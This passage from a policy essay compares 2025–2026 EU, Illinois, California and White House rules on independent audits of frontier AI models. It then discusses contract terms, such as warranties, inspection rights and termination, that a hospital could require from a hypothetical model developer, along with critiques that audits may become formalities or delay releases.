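The developer should not decide alone what counts as a large change. Illinois's 2026 law on frontier AI requires a new public report when a developer "substantially" modifies a model, but lets each large developer describe how it decides when a change is substantial.

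### What current rules require

Of the five sets of rules in the table, only the European code calls for outside evaluators to test a model before release, and developers choose whether to sign it.

| Rules | Independence | Access and evidence | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Qualified evaluators from outside the company | Evaluators test the model; their findings go into a report to the EU's AI Office | Before release, with two exceptions |
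| Illinois SB 315 | No financial interest on either side; pay cannot depend on the result | All materials "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents | Every year from January 1, 2028; no outside review before release |
| California SB 813 | The state will set criteria; market-rate fees allowed | Applicants describe their tests and methods to the state | Criteria due by January 1, 2028; no developer has to have an audit |
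| California AB 1405 | No relationship that would impair independence; auditors cannot review their own work | The report must list material gaps in evidence and access | Auditors must register from January 1, 2029; no audit required before release |
| White House accord (September 2026) | An "independent external auditor or evaluator" | Assessments of whether controls, monitoring and detection work | Companies to hire the auditor by December 31, 2026; no link to any release |

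The European code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models. A developer that has signed the code can skip the outside evaluation if its new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. It can also skip the evaluation if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator, which could happen often while evaluators are so scarce. Gomez and colleagues explain that a separate rule requires a signatory to make somebody responsible for checking its risk management procedures and to report the results to its board, but lets its own staff do the checking.

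The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the final text of SB 315, is the strictest of the American laws. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train very large models. By the time a covered developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its own risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part, though it could comply by stating that none did. An annual auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, which includes following the developer's own safety framework, so a company could follow a weak framework and still receive a good report.

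The Illinois auditor must describe its methods, conflicts of interest and the information it reviewed, and list any material deviations from the law. The developer publishes the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it and must describe the nature of each redaction as far as it safely can. Regulators can also request the report, but the law allows the same redactions in their copy.

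Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law requires independent audits. California has since passed two further laws that regulate auditors but do not require developers to be audited. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state will designate organisations with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards will be relevant but not conclusive.

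California's law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Its independence rule is broader than Illinois's, which prohibits a "financial interest in the other party" and might not cover a large sales partnership like the one between Accenture and Anthropic. California also excludes auditors whose business relationships would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Auditors must disclose what they could not examine, but the report goes to the company and no one is required to publish it. Licensed accountants can follow their own professional standards instead.

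The White House accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it names no common auditor or testing method. At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The deadline for hiring the auditor is a month earlier, so the first auditors may start work before there are agreed standards to check against.

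The American government also reviews some models itself before release. Trump signed an order in June 2026 that set a 30-day review period, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, but the industry objected. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that the administration won't publish its voluntary framework for evaluating models, a decision that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called "baffling". Buyers therefore can't look up the criteria a model had to meet to pass this review.

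Congress may go further. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would place outside evaluators at AI developers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft Anthropic has circulated, under which registered evaluators would report any imminent severe risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model. Tam notes in *United States*, a November survey of the rules, that none of the bills in Congress with mandatory audits or pre-deployment evaluations has become law.

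### Terms a buyer can write

Almost no law makes a release depend on an audit, so a buyer who wants an audit has to ask for it. Suppose a hospital group wants Larkmoor's model to help run its computer network. The group cares about the intrusion claim because the model will work inside that network.

Before signing, the hospital should get the report directly from the auditor, along with written confirmation that the conclusion has not lapsed. It should also ask the auditor to agree in writing that the hospital may rely on the report, because auditors often accept legal duties only to their client. The hospital and Larkmoor can then go through the unresolved defeaters. Larkmoor might answer one with a new test, and the hospital might deal with another by denying the model access to patient records. If the hospital accepts a defeater without resolving it, it should record who accepted it and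 why.

A warranty is a promise in the contract that a stated fact is true. Larkmoor could warrant that it supplies the audited build, that it disclosed every intrusion test it ran, and that its statements to the auditor were accurate and complete. These warranties are more useful than one that the model is "safe", which Larkmoor would probably refuse to give and a court would struggle to interpret. The hospital can also ask for a term that entitles it to a refund if a warranty turns out to be wrong, even by honest mistake. Illinois's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk would not help the hospital in that case, because it excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

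The right to inspect should let the hospital run statistical tests without violating Larkmoor's terms of use, and let the auditor return after a serious incident. Larkmoor could give 30 days' notice of planned changes and same-day notice of urgent security fixes. It would keep the old build available during the notice period, since a warning is of little use to a hospital that must accept the change anyway.

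The hospital could terminate the contract if Larkmoor refused an inspection, broke a warranty, or did not provide a new report within, say, 60 days of the conclusion lapsing. The hospital also needs a plan for losing the model suddenly. Fortune reports that in June 2026 the American government effectively took two of Anthropic's models off the market by imposing export controls, then allowed them back after the company had strengthened their security. Tam advises companies to limit the permissions they give AI systems and to have a way of suspending autonomous functions, which would both help the hospital whatever Larkmoor agreed to.

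Government purchasing rules contain some of these terms. In April 2025 the White House budget office instructed federal agencies, in memorandum M-25-22, to write contracts that let them regularly monitor an AI system's performance and risks and that protect them from dependence on one supplier. The memorandum also addresses notice before a vendor adds new AI features, but it does not make an independent audit of the developer's safety case a condition of the contract. The European Union's optional model clauses for public buyers of AI include a right to audit the supplier. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments go further, setting the strictest audit terms for health and defence and requiring developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. An insurer that might have to pay for an intrusion would have its own reasons to read the audit report closely.

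A single hospital has little power to change a large developer's standard contract. It might do better to join other hospitals in asking for the same terms, because Larkmoor could then satisfy all of them with one audit.

### Formality and delay

Critics doubt that audits will change what developers do. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) also reports that she co-wrote a paper warning that auditors could become too close to the companies and that rules could protect large developers from competition.

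The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards. Its representative, Laura Bennett, told legislators that a registry without such standards would lead to inconsistent audits and "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, who testified for the bill, said that businesses would not work without audited financial statements, and that registered auditors could give the public similar confidence in AI.

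Bennett's criticism points to a weakness in the comparison with financial audits, since AI auditors have no equivalent of the detailed accounting rules that financial auditors apply. California has partly answered her by requiring criteria for its expert organisations a year before the registry opens. But a list of qualified auditors would still not settle how much evidence is enough for a claim like Larkmoor's. As a further safeguard, Brundage and colleagues propose a body that would inspect auditors' work and could revoke their accreditation.

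Bogen is right that an auditor cannot make a developer fix anything, but a buyer can refuse to sign its own contract until Larkmoor resolves a finding. The buyer can also ask the auditor how many of its recent clients had to narrow a claim, repeat a test or postpone a release. If none did, the audits may have been a formality, though the clients may all have been excellent. Annual checks of whether a company followed its own framework seem especially likely to become formalities.

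How long an audit delays a release depends on when the auditor does the work. If a developer releases a model every 110 days, a 30-day review that starts only when the model is finished takes up about 27 per cent of the interval, and a 90-day review about 82 per cent. Gomez and colleagues expect audits of a model to cause the most friction, because they can hold up its release directly, while audits of security systems and governance mostly take place outside the release schedule. If Larkmoor's auditor finishes the security and governance audits between releases, only the tests of the final build need to delay the launch.

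Some delay would remain, and it could do harm if the model was useful. A hospital that waits a month for the report goes without the model's help in finding weaknesses in its own network. Larkmoor could reduce that harm by first releasing the model without network tools, so that customers could use it for other work while the auditor tested the intrusion claim. The expense of an audit is a bigger worry for small developers, but Illinois exempts those with revenue of $500 million or less, and Anthropic's draft bill would cover only companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A small developer could still have to pay for an audit if its customers insisted on one.
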